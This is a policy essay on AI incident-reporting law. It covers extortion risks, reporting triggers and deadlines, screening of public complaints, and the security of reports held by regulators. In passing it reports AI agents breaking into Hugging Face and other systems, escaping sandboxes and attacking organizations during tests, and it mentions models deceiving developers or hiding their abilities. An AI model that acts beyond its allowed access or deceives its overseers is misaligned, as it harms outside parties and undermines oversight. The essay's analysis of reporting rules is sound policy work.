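If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported the case in which its agents broke into a system and left out the one in which they misused a site they were allowed to visit. That distinction is defensible, but the Act does not clearly make it. OpenAI therefore could not have been certain that it owed no report, and anyone who noticed the messages on the wiki before September could have threatened to tell the AI Office, though there is no sign that anyone did.

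OpenAI also remained under scrutiny after reporting. The AI Office judged its Hugging Face disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing. The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI Act exempts research and that legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests.

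### Broader triggers and overloaded agencies

Several proposals would expand the range of events that must be reported. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events and failures of safety or security. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Both proposals would give governments much more information before a disaster.

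A broad trigger reduces an extortionist's leverage only if a company can tell quickly whether an event falls under it. A company can't quickly apply "unexpected" because the word depends on what somebody expected. A trigger such as "a model accessed or altered a computer system outside the developer's control without the owner's permission" would work better because it can often be checked in logs. It would cover the Hugging Face and German wiki cases. It would miss a model that deceived its developer without accessing or altering an outside system, so the deception clause would still be needed.

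Critics of broad triggers usually object that they flood the agency with reports. They have raised this objection to the rule that will implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law. CIRCIA will require companies in 16 sectors to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule proposed in 2024 would cover every company in those sectors that is not a small business, as well as some small businesses.

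Under that proposal, a company must report an incident that causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; a significant disruption of operations; or a significant compromise through a third party. The affected system does not have to be critical infrastructure. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that several participants at town halls in June 2026 said this would inundate CISA with low-value reports. CISA had already asked for examples of incidents that should not qualify, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

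That objection is weaker for AI laws, which cover only a few developers. But nobody outside those companies knows how often their models escape a sandbox, so a near-miss rule might produce far more reports than legislators expect. A broad trigger also gives an extortionist more possible violations to look for and leaves the agency holding more sensitive files. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving the agency limited power to adjust the list, so it can drop types of event it already understands. Listing exclusions by name, as CISA invited companies to do, would reduce both the number of reports and the uncertainty about what must be reported.

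CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It sent a draft to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Such reviews can take up to 90 days. The draft was not public when Wiley described the process in October in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so the reporting trigger may have changed.

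### When the clock starts

Existing rules start their clocks at quite different moments.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state |
| CIRCIA, incidents (pending) | The company reasonably believes an incident has occurred | 72 hours | CISA |
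| CIRCIA, ransoms (pending) | The company pays | 24 hours | CISA |
| SEC Item 1.05 | The company decides the incident is material | 4 business days | The public |

A rule could also start the clock when the event happens. That time is often easy to establish afterwards, but the company may not know about the event when the clock starts. Under a 72-hour rule of this kind, OpenAI could have missed the deadline before it realized that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

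Starting the reporting clock at discovery is fairer, but "discovery" could mean the first alert, the first outside complaint or the moment an engineer works out what happened. An extortionist can exploit this ambiguity by messaging the company about the problem, which creates a dated record that somebody there had heard of it. The extortionist can later argue that the clock started then, even if the message contained no evidence.

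If the reporting period starts only when a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, an unsupported claim from a stranger will rarely start it. An attacker could still choose when it starts by sending convincing proof. The company should therefore record when it received each piece of evidence and what it concluded, although this adds work during an emergency.

The SEC's clock gives the company the most control because it starts when the company itself decides that an incident is material, so an outsider cannot start it. But a company that doesn't want to report can put off the decision, and the ban on unreasonable delay is open to argument. An adversary could make a strong threat with stolen emails in which staff called an incident serious weeks before the formal decision. For AI incidents, reasonable belief is probably the best of these options because it protects companies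 from baseless claims without letting them choose their own deadline.

### How long the deadline should be

A short deadline gets information to people while they can still act on it. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Fischer and Presta use both cases to argue that companies now decide for themselves how and when to report.

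More companies will miss a short deadline, however, and being late gives the threat its force. A developer still reconstructing the path of several hundred agents may miss a 72-hour deadline but easily meet a 15-day one. A longer deadline gives companies more time to report lawfully and with little burden, so a threat made during that time carries little weight. But the authorities remain uninformed in the meantime, which is unacceptable if a model is still loose. The states' separate 24-hour deadline for imminent danger is therefore sensible.

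Overlapping deadlines give extortionists more opportunities. A company might have to report the same event within three days in New York, five in Europe and 15 in California, and an extortionist needs only one missed deadline. California's law offers a partial remedy. According to Wilson Sonsini, Cal OES may designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows it then counts as compliant in California.

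CIRCIA has a comparable exception for companies that must send another federal agency a substantially similar report on a similar timescale. But as Fein and colleagues note, the proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. Without one, the exception does not simplify reporting.

### Public or confidential reports

The best-developed argument about making incident reports public is over the SEC's four-business-day disclosure rule, Item 1.05. A company can delay disclosure if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, but not just because the company is negotiating a ransom.

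On 22 May 2025 five banking and securities trade groups asked the SEC to rescind the requirement. Their case appears in SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident* (2025), and rests on six grounds:

- Public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure.
- The delay mechanism is complex and narrow, and interferes with incident response and police investigations.
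- Companies struggle to tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones.
- Ransomware criminals have "weaponized" the requirement for extortion, and disclosure may attract further attacks.
- Premature disclosure can worsen a company's insurance and liability problems.
- The requirement discourages candid communication inside companies.

The evidence for the extortion claim is thin. The petition refers to "multiple instances" but cites only one, ALPHV's complaint against MeridianLink, which the gang filed before the rule applied. Better support comes from Erez Liebermann, a partner at the law firm Debevoise and a former SEC enforcement official, who said attackers have explicitly referred to the SEC's requirements in negotiations. He added that a filing can strengthen the attacker's position by confirming that the theft or outage is material. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack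 rule*, which reports these remarks, notes that Debevoise helped prepare a separate letter urging repeal.

The petitioners would gain from repeal. Many banks are listed companies, and without the rule a breached bank's main reporting duty would be to notify its regulators confidentially. The same groups lobbied to preserve a 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information privately. Their position is consistent, but it also suits companies that would rather not tell investors about a breach.

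Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, made the case for investors in reply. He told American Banker that calling a filing a roadmap for attackers "is a stretch", because the rule does not require a company to reveal which flaw the attacker used or how. Dalton sees public disclosure, which lets investors judge how well a company manages its risks, as a complement to the private sharing that helps defenders. He thinks repeal would hide from the public how often incidents happen and how severe they are.

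Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America, one of the petitioners, answered that automated AI systems could use even a filing without technical detail to choose which banks to probe. American Banker countered with research from 2024 and early 2025 in which AI mostly sped up familiar attack methods. That research is out of date, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without human direction. Dortch's scenario is therefore plausible, though ransomware gangs already advertise their victims on leak sites.

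The rule also produces few filings. In the two years after the SEC clarified its scope in 2024, 29 companies disclosed a material incident under it and 50 disclosed incidents voluntarily, according to a Debevoise tracker. The rule remains in force, and the SEC does not appear to have proposed repealing it. But SEC Chair Paul Atkins is reviewing corporate disclosure requirements generally, and Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the rule in 2023, is now in the majority.

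A company that has publicly announced an AI incident no longer needs to pay an extortionist to keep quiet about it. But a public announcement hurts a company more than a confidential report to a regulator, so requiring one would make companies more tempted to hide incidents. A confidential report ends the threat of exposure to that regulator, though the extortionist can still threaten to tell everyone else.

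Confidentiality also means the public learns only what companies volunteer. California incident reports go to the state, so the public would not have learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from one even if the reporting requirement had been broader. A reasonable compromise is a confidential report followed by a public summary once the developer has fixed the problem. The agency would need to set a deadline for the summary, or a developer could keep the incident secret by never declaring the problem fixed.

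### A short notice followed by a full report

Much of the conflict between speed and accuracy disappears if the first report can be very short. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice when a fuller report would interfere with containing the incident, then provide the details once they have resolved it or when officials ask. CIRCIA's proposed rule similarly lets companies send supplemental reports when they learn something substantially new. OpenAI's experience in Australia supports this approach, as the company apologized for finishing its internal investigation before sharing preliminary findings.

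The state AI laws require only a few items in an incident report, roughly what a first notice should contain, and they do not require a full report afterwards. A regulator might therefore learn that an incident happened without learning how the models escaped, how long the developer took to notice or whether anything similar had happened before.

A short notice helps against extortion because a company can file it on time, even in a doubtful case, before it understands everything. But some notices will be wrong, and an opponent could compare the notice with the full report and accuse the company of lying. California's ban on false or misleading statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Rule-writers should make clear that this protection covers first notices and that promptly correcting one is not evidence of deceit.

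The full report would also do more harm if it leaked. Participants at the CIRCIA town halls warned about collecting details of companies' system architecture, controls and unfixed vulnerabilities in one place, and CISA signaled that it might narrow what reports must contain. For AI incidents, the developer could leave the details needed to exploit an unfixed flaw out of the written report and show them to officials in person. The agency would then find it harder to check the account later or share it with experts elsewhere.

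### Periodic reports

Some information can wait for a regular summary. Large developers must already send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Arnold and Llerena would rely more on periodic reporting and let companies anonymize and aggregate some of what they disclose. They cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which argues that regular reports save time and avoid rushed assessments just before a release.

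Periodic reporting weakens threats because minor events have no individual deadlines. If the rule lets a company add an overlooked event to the next summary without penalty, an extortionist who finds the omission has little leverage. But a company could use the same leniency to delay reporting bad news. The duty to summarize "any assessment" also gives a developer a reason to assess less, so Arnold and Llerena want the law to set minimum requirements for the assessments.

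Anonymity would be weak because there are so few developers. An entry about agents that broke into a model-sharing platform would identify OpenAI even if the summary didn't name it. Periodic reports are also too slow when somebody outside the company needs to act. Hugging Face needed to know quickly who had broken in and what they had taken, although Arnold and Llerena think events like that intrusion may allow a relaxed timetable. Periodic reporting suits near misses that the developer contained on its own systems, such as a model's failed attempt to leave its sandbox.

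## Screening reports from the public

Anyone can report an AI incident through California's portal in a few minutes. An agency may need hours to check the report, and the accused developer may have to search its logs to respond. Since 1998, US copyright law has relied on accusations that take little effort to make, so its record is the best guide to what can go wrong.

### How a copyright notice works

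The DMCA protects online services from paying damages for their users' copyright infringement if they meet certain conditions. A service that hosts users' material must follow a procedure described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*:

1. A copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the material that allegedly infringes it.
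2. The host promptly removes the material.
3. The host tells the user who posted it.
4. The user may send a counter-notice to say that the removal was a mistake.
5. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the sender of the original notice has sued the user.

No judge or official reviews the claim before the material comes down. The two sides also take different risks. The sender must state that the notice is accurate, but swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner. To contest the removal, the user must swear to a good faith belief that it was a mistake, provide a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.

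### Why hosts remove first

A host may legally ignore a takedown notice, but it then risks losing its protection from liability. Courts can award up to $150,000 per work for willful copyright infringement. A 1% chance of paying that is an expected cost of $1,500, far more than most hosts earn from a single upload. A host that removes lawful material risks little, because the user would have to prove a loss and the terms of service often rule out a claim.

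For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of copyright takedown notices. Most services said they removed material when they were unsure about a claim, and four removed everything they were asked to. One described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Counter-notices did little to correct mistakes. Only one respondent received more than a handful a year, and some large services that handled thousands of notices received none.

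In March 2026, the Supreme Court weakened the threat of liability behind hosts' excessive removals. In *Cox v. Sony*, it held that an internet provider is not liable just because it knows that some customers infringe copyright. The provider must have encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Justice Sotomayor warned that internet providers now have little reason to comply with the DMCA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, doubts that the ruling lets platforms ignore takedown notices. If hosts start to reject more notices, that will be good evidence that lopsided penalties caused the excessive removals.

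### How many notices are wrong

Urban and colleagues also measured the quality of the notices. They drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108 million that the Lumen archive, a public collection of takedown notices, received between May and October 2013. Law students and the researchers checked each request by hand.

In 4.2% of requests, the targeted material plainly did not match the work that the sender wanted to protect. At that rate, the whole archive for those six months would contain about 4.5 million such requests. The researchers found reasons to question the validity of 28.4% of requests. Some did not properly meet the statute's requirements, and others targeted material that might qualify as fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

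In a separate sample of about 1,700 requests to Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample, all of them probably invalid. Without them, the figure was 36.8%.

Nearly all the requests in the main sample concerned Google's web search, so these figures reveal little about other services. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* made this objection and also attacked the study's funding. Urban and colleagues had disclosed Google's gift and said that no funder saw the results before publication. Their method probably undercounted errors, because they presumed a request was valid if the targeted page had disappeared, and Google withheld some of the notices it had rejected.

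The study also measures carelessness better than malice, and carelessness alone does not make a notice vexatious. Automated systems appear to have sent every request in the main sample, and some senders were still targeting file-sharing sites that had closed a year earlier.

### Christopher Brady's strikes

Christopher Brady of Omaha sent YouTube deliberately false copyright notices. According to YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019), Brady falsely claimed in January 2019 to own videos by two people who posted about the game Minecraft. YouTube removed the videos and gave each account two "strikes". It generally closes an account after a third.

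Brady then anonymously offered to withdraw the claims against one of them for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin, and asked the other for $300 or $200. Brady threatened to file again if they did not pay. This was a small case of compliance extortion. Brady needed neither stolen files nor a true accusation, because YouTube's own policy imposed penalties based on unproven claims.

YouTube learned of the scheme only after the victims described it publicly. It later traced at least 15 online identities to Brady. Its complaint also accused Brady of filing false notices against a third user to obtain the user's home address, which a counter-notice must include. Six days after sending a counter-notice, the user reported that a hoax emergency call had brought police to their home. YouTube inferred from the timing that Brady was responsible.

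Brady settled in October 2019, apologized, admitted sending dozens of false notices and agreed to pay $25,000, according to the EFF (2019), a digital rights group.

### Google's suit over 117,000 web addresses

Google's *Complaint* (2023) accused two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, of using at least 65 Google accounts to file false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Many of the addresses belonged to online T-shirt shops, and the men appeared to be connected with rival shops. Google suspected that their notices against another half a million addresses were also false.

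The senders of the notices used false names, and some posed as Amazon, Elon Musk or the Los Angeles Lakers. They did so even though Google's form required each sender to swear that the copyright owner had authorized them and warned that false claims could lead to damages.

In *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, Google announced that the claims had removed "over 100,000 businesses' websites" and cost the owners millions of dollars. In its complaint, however, Google counted web addresses. One shop can have thousands of them, so the number of businesses was probably much smaller.

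The defendants never responded, and a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Google a default judgment on 27 September 2024 (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024). Google had asked for an order to stop the notices, not for money, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. It got the order, but a US injunction may do little to deter people in Vietnam who can open new accounts under new names.

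### Why section 512(f) deters so little

Both lawsuits relied on section 512(f) of the DMCA. It imposes liability for damages and legal fees on anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing. The victim has to prove what the sender knew. Courts have accepted a sender's sincere belief even when the sender did not investigate fully, so careless senders usually escape liability. Even a victim who wins can recover only proven losses, which may be less than the cost of the case.

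YouTube and Google could afford to sue anyway, but a Minecraft player whose video has been taken down generally can't. Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) complained that the section has "no real teeth", and the services Urban and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed.

The state AI laws avoid the DMCA's worst feature, since a public report doesn't automatically suspend a model or fine its developer. If legislators made developers pause a release whenever somebody filed a complaint, a competitor could delay a model as easily as Brady removed a video.

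### Access requests made to collect damages

The GDPR lets people ask an organization whether it holds their personal data and get a copy. The organization may charge a fee or refuse if it can show that a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Some people send requests hoping that the organization will make a mistake and owe them compensation.

The EU's Court of Justice considered how to apply this test in a case involving Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany. A man in Austria signed up for its newsletter and 13 days later asked for the data it held on him. The company refused because, according to media reports and lawyers' newsletters, he routinely did this to many companies and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000.

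The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a press release on the ruling, explains that even a first request can be excessive. The company must prove that the person made the request to artificially create the conditions for a compensation claim, rather than to check how the company was using their data. A court can consider whether the person needed to provide the data, how soon afterwards they made the request, and whether they had made many similar requests and claims. The German court still had to decide the optician's case. According to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, companies will probably find the test hard to meet.

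The court also limited the reward for abuse. Claimants must prove that they suffered actual damage, and they get no compensation if their own conduct was its main cause. These limits may deter more abuse than the test of motive, because a company can defeat a claim for compensation without proving the claimant's motive.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a broader exception in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A company could refuse an access request if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must approve the change.

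The proposed wording could apply to legitimate requests. In 2023 the same court ruled that a patient considering suing a dentist could demand a free copy of the dental records, though the patient's purpose was arguably not data protection. The wording could also apply to requests from employees in a dispute with their employer.

A test of motive would work even worse for AI incident reports than for access requests. Refusing an access request mainly affects the person who made it, but a hostile incident report can still be accurate, and ignoring it could endanger the public.

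### Reports written by AI

Fake reports used to take some effort to write, but AI has made them easy to produce. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program that transfers data across networks. He wrote that the share of the project's security reports describing a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. Many of the bad reports were long, confident and written by AI. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

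Banning AI-written reports would be a poor solution. In 2025, Stenberg also credited a researcher who used AI tools with a list of problems that led to about 50 fixes. Current models are much better at finding flaws, as OpenAI's models showed when they escaped their sandbox. People who don't write English well may also use AI to describe something they really saw. Whether staff can check the facts in a report matters more than who or what wrote it.

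Ending the rewards removed a reason to send junk, but it also meant that people who found real flaws went unpaid. The AI incident laws offer the public no reward, so agencies can't reduce junk reports this way. Someone who floods an agency with reports will probably be trying to hurt a company or hide a genuine report.

### Breaches that never happened

A gang called 0APT appeared on 28 January 2026 and listed more than 200 supposed ransomware victims in about a week. According to Intel 471 (2026), the first names on the site were fictitious, but 0APT soon added real organizations, some of which reportedly began emergency investigations. Computer Weekly reported that the list included BASF, Foxconn and Hitachi, and that at least two of the alleged victims had found no intrusion. GuidePoint Security (2026) judged that a listing was almost certainly invented if the company had found no ransom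 note, encrypted files or message from the gang.

The rival gang KryBit later broke into 0APT's servers and published its internal files. According to the security company Halcyon, the files confirmed that 0APT had made up all of its more than 190 victims. Another group, Mogilevich, had already confessed in March 2024 to inventing breaches to attract attention, which it used to sell fake hacking tools to other criminals, according to WatchGuard's *Ransomware*.

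Companies still couldn't safely ignore 0APT. A Halcyon executive told CyberScoop that its ransomware worked, so the group could have carried out a real attack. A frontier developer would be in a similar position if a stranger announced the theft of its model weights. It would have to check, and proving that nobody copied a file can take much longer than claiming that somebody did. At least under a "reasonable belief" rule, the claim alone would not start the reporting clock.

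### The arithmetic of triage

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 public reports in a year, of which 20 are genuine. Its staff screen them quickly and investigate any that look serious. The screen catches 90% of the genuine reports, which is 18, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98. Staff then have 116 reports to investigate, which takes 464 hours at four hours each.

Now someone adds 9,000 bogus reports, and the screen also wrongly flags 10% of these. The agency has 1,016 reports to investigate, which takes 4,064 hours, and still only 18 are genuine. The share of flagged reports that are genuine has fallen from about one in six to one in 56.

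The extra 3,600 hours would occupy about two full-time employees for a year. A state could handle that workload if the reports arrived evenly, but not if they all came in the week after a real incident. If the agency had only its original 464 hours and reviewed flagged reports at random, it would find about two of the 20 genuine reports on average.

A better screen would help, but to bring the work back to 464 hours and still catch 18 genuine reports, the agency would need to cut the screen's rate of wrong flags from 10% to just under 1%. Attackers will also write reports to get through the screen. If half of the 9,000 bogus reports got through, the work would rise to 18,464 hours.

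The statutes let agencies ignore public reports. In this example, an agency that did so would save all the hours spent reading them but lose all 20 genuine reports. It needs ways to reduce the volume of reports without driving away the people it wants to hear from, including those whose complaints a company disputes.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework therefore called for special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

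OpenAI said The Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It said it had tried to make this clear in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, according to Fortune (2026).

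This complaint was disputed but not vexatious. The two sides mainly disagreed about what a sentence required, and OpenAI's admission that the sentence was ambiguous is good evidence that someone could sincerely read it as the Midas Project did. The group also argued under its own name and pointed to published documents. By contrast, the T-shirt sellers who claimed to represent Elon Musk knew their claim was false.

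An agency should handle vexatious reports and disputed complaints differently. It can close a vexatious report and record who sent it. It should answer a disputed complaint even if the company turns out to be right, because every developer can learn from the answer how the regulator will read similar wording. If the agency rejects the complaint, it should not count that against the complainant. Otherwise watchdogs would bring only cases they were certain to win, and ambiguous rules would not be clarified.

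The accusation still hurt OpenAI. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public could not tell whether anyone had examined the claim. Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher in its article and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the allegation. A prompt public decision would have been fairer to both sides.

### Which remedies work, and whom they put off

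**Identity checks.** An agency can verify who is filing. Asking for a name without verifying it achieves little, since one person can use many (Brady used 15 identities). The agency can also keep the filer's name from the accused company, which may retaliate. One online service told Urban and colleagues about allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed copyright complaints to learn a former wife's address.

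Even a confidential check will put off employees who fear a leak and foreigners without an accepted form of identification. Suppose it blocks 95% of the bogus reports in the triage example but also deters a quarter of everyone else:

| Situation | Reports received | Reports flagged | Genuine reports flagged | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year, no identity check | 1,000 | 116 | 18 | 464 |
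| Normal year, identity check | 750 | 87 | 13.5 | 348 |
| Flood, no identity check | 10,000 | 1,016 | 18 | 4,064 |
| Flood, identity check | 1,200 | 132 | 13.5 | 528 |

In a normal year, the identity check saves 116 hours but loses four or five genuine reports, which isn't worth it. During a flood, it saves more than 3,500 hours. An agency with only 464 hours available would then find about 12 genuine reports with the check and two without it. The agency should therefore require identification only when reports surge. But someone could start a flood on purpose to silence anonymous reporters, so the agency should always accept anonymous reports that have strong evidence.

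Urban and colleagues recommend that senders of copyright notices swear to the substance of their claims. This would discourage careless senders within reach of a US court, but it would not have stopped Brady, who was already swearing falsely. It might also deter honest people who are unsure of the law. The recording industry's trade body made a similar objection to warnings on notice forms about liability. Urban and colleagues answered that notices from individuals to Google Search rose more than sevenfold between 2009 and 2012, though notices were increasing generally.

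For AI incidents, the statement should cover only what the person saw and honestly believes, because few outsiders could swear that a model had "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Asking for dates, account names and copies of a model's output would quickly expose a fabrication like 0APT's. Online services also told Urban and colleagues that web forms generally improved the quality of complaints, although some feared that the forms would make automated filing easier. But a person harmed by someone else's use of a model may have no records, and an employee's best evidence may be confidential. People can also fake evidence, as Brady did by sending links to copies of the disputed videos as proof of ownership. The most useful details are those that staff can compare with an independent record, such as the time of an attack on another company's server.

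A cap on reports per person would stop one obsessive filer, like the person who sent more than half of the Google Image Search sample. It would do little against someone with 65 accounts unless the agency also verified identities. It would also restrict watchdogs and security researchers, who file often because they look for problems. Online services found that first-time and occasional senders were the least reliable, so a cap could favor less reliable filers. An agency should instead restrict people it has caught lying, however few reports they have filed.

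Requiring a review before a report can trigger a penalty removes most of the leverage that Brady had, without deterring honest reporters. It also delays action when a report is true. An agency could keep the power to act within hours if a named official had examined the evidence and found an imminent danger.

Under the DMCA, people accused of copyright infringement can respond only after their material is taken down, and they must then wait at least ten business days for it to be restored. An AI developer should be able to respond to a report before an agency penalizes it or publishes a finding. But showing the developer the report may reveal who wrote it or give the company time to alter or delete records, and insiders will hesitate to report if they expect either. The agency can reduce both risks by securing the relevant logs first and then giving the developer only a summary of the allegation.

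**Published complaint statistics.** Urban and colleagues could measure errors only because some companies sent their notices to a public archive, and they recommend making all senders do so. AI agencies can't safely publish every report, but they could publish how many they received, how many they investigated and what they found. They shouldn't publish raw complaint totals for each developer, because a rival could inflate them by filing more complaints. Totals of confirmed incidents would be harder to manipulate. Agencies should also combine small categories, because an employee might not report a problem if the statistics would show a single report about their company and they would be the obvious suspect.

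## Keeping submitted reports from attackers and rivals

The genuine reports that an agency stores after screening are worth stealing. An account of how a model escaped its sandbox may describe a vulnerability that the developer has not fixed, or one that also exists in other developers' systems. A summary of risks from internal use can reveal an unreleased model's capabilities. The supporting evidence may contain trade secrets, such as how a company organizes its agents.

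Thorough reports do the most damage if they leak. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a company should record when somebody compromises an AI agent. The list includes message histories, the model's reasoning, the tools it used and its permissions, though a company need not send all of that to an agency. The experts also said someone might attack a company just to make it file a report that exposes its secrets. That attack is hypothetical, but intruders have broken into regulators' systems several times.

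### Break-ins at regulators

In 2016 a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, allegedly got past the login controls on EDGAR, the system through which listed companies file documents with the SEC. Ieremenko took "test files", which companies can send in advance to check that EDGAR will process the real filing. Some contained quarterly results that the companies had not yet announced. According to the SEC's (2019) complaint against nine defendants, traders used these results to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings releases between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. Three of the defendants later settled, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020).

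A test would have worked just as well with made-up figures, so the SEC didn't need to hold the confidential ones. The traders only needed to see the figures shortly before the public did. Someone who read a listed AI developer's incident report before the incident became public could trade on it in the same way.

CISA, which will receive the reports CIRCIA requires, has also had a break-in. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got into its Chemical Security Assessment Tool through an Ivanti remote-access device. Days earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's products. The tool held chemical plants' inventories, security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses, according to CISA's (2024) letter to the companies. It also held personal details of 506,191 people whom the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. The program behind the tool had expired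 in July 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft After Hacker Breached CSAT*, but CISA still had the data.

CISA told the companies that it had encrypted the data and found no evidence of theft. But its parent department told Congress in a notice that the system was "antiquated" and that CISA could see too little of what had happened inside it to rule out theft with much confidence. Senator Grassley (2025) attached the notice to a letter demanding answers.

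The best evidence of how a breach affects reporting comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 US banks. Intruders had access to more than 100 of its email accounts and about 150,000 emails between May 2023 and February 2025, according to Banking Dive. The OCC (2025) said the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Banks also regularly send the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses. Two months after discovering the breach, the OCC had not told the banks whether the intruders had read any of these assessments.

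JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically, as Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*. Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citigroup, which was under closer supervision than its peers, continued to send information electronically. A source told Banking Dive that Citigroup had never emailed classified information.

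The OCC could still send examiners into the banks to read documents there, but California has no examiners inside AI companies. If a breach at Cal OES led developers to send only the four items SB 53 requires, the state would have few other ways to learn the rest.

European agencies have similar problems. In March 2026 thieves took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account that supports its public websites, and a gang published the data. CERT-EU (2026), the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, traced the theft to a tampered security scanner that the Commission had received through normal software updates. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected, and CERT-EU did not list AI incident reports among the stolen files. But the files included bounced emails that may quote messages from the sites' users. An agency that takes public reports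 through a website could leak them the same way, even if its main database was secure.

### China's 48-hour rule

A government can also misuse reports it obtained lawfully. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to tell its industry ministry about software vulnerabilities within 48 hours of discovering them. The rules also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the ministry and the product's owner. The ministry therefore usually learns of a flaw while attackers can still use it.

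According to Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of hand* (2023), the industry ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT, China's emergency response center for computer attacks. CNCERT distributes vulnerability data to a group of partners. These include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor that researchers have connected to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem.

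This shows that the reports can reach the intelligence service, but it does not quite prove that the service uses them in attacks. The evidence of such use is stronger for an older, voluntary database that the Ministry of State Security runs itself. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the ministry had held back severe flaws from publication while its hackers exploited them. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the US congressional commission USCC, likewise concluded that the ministry exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

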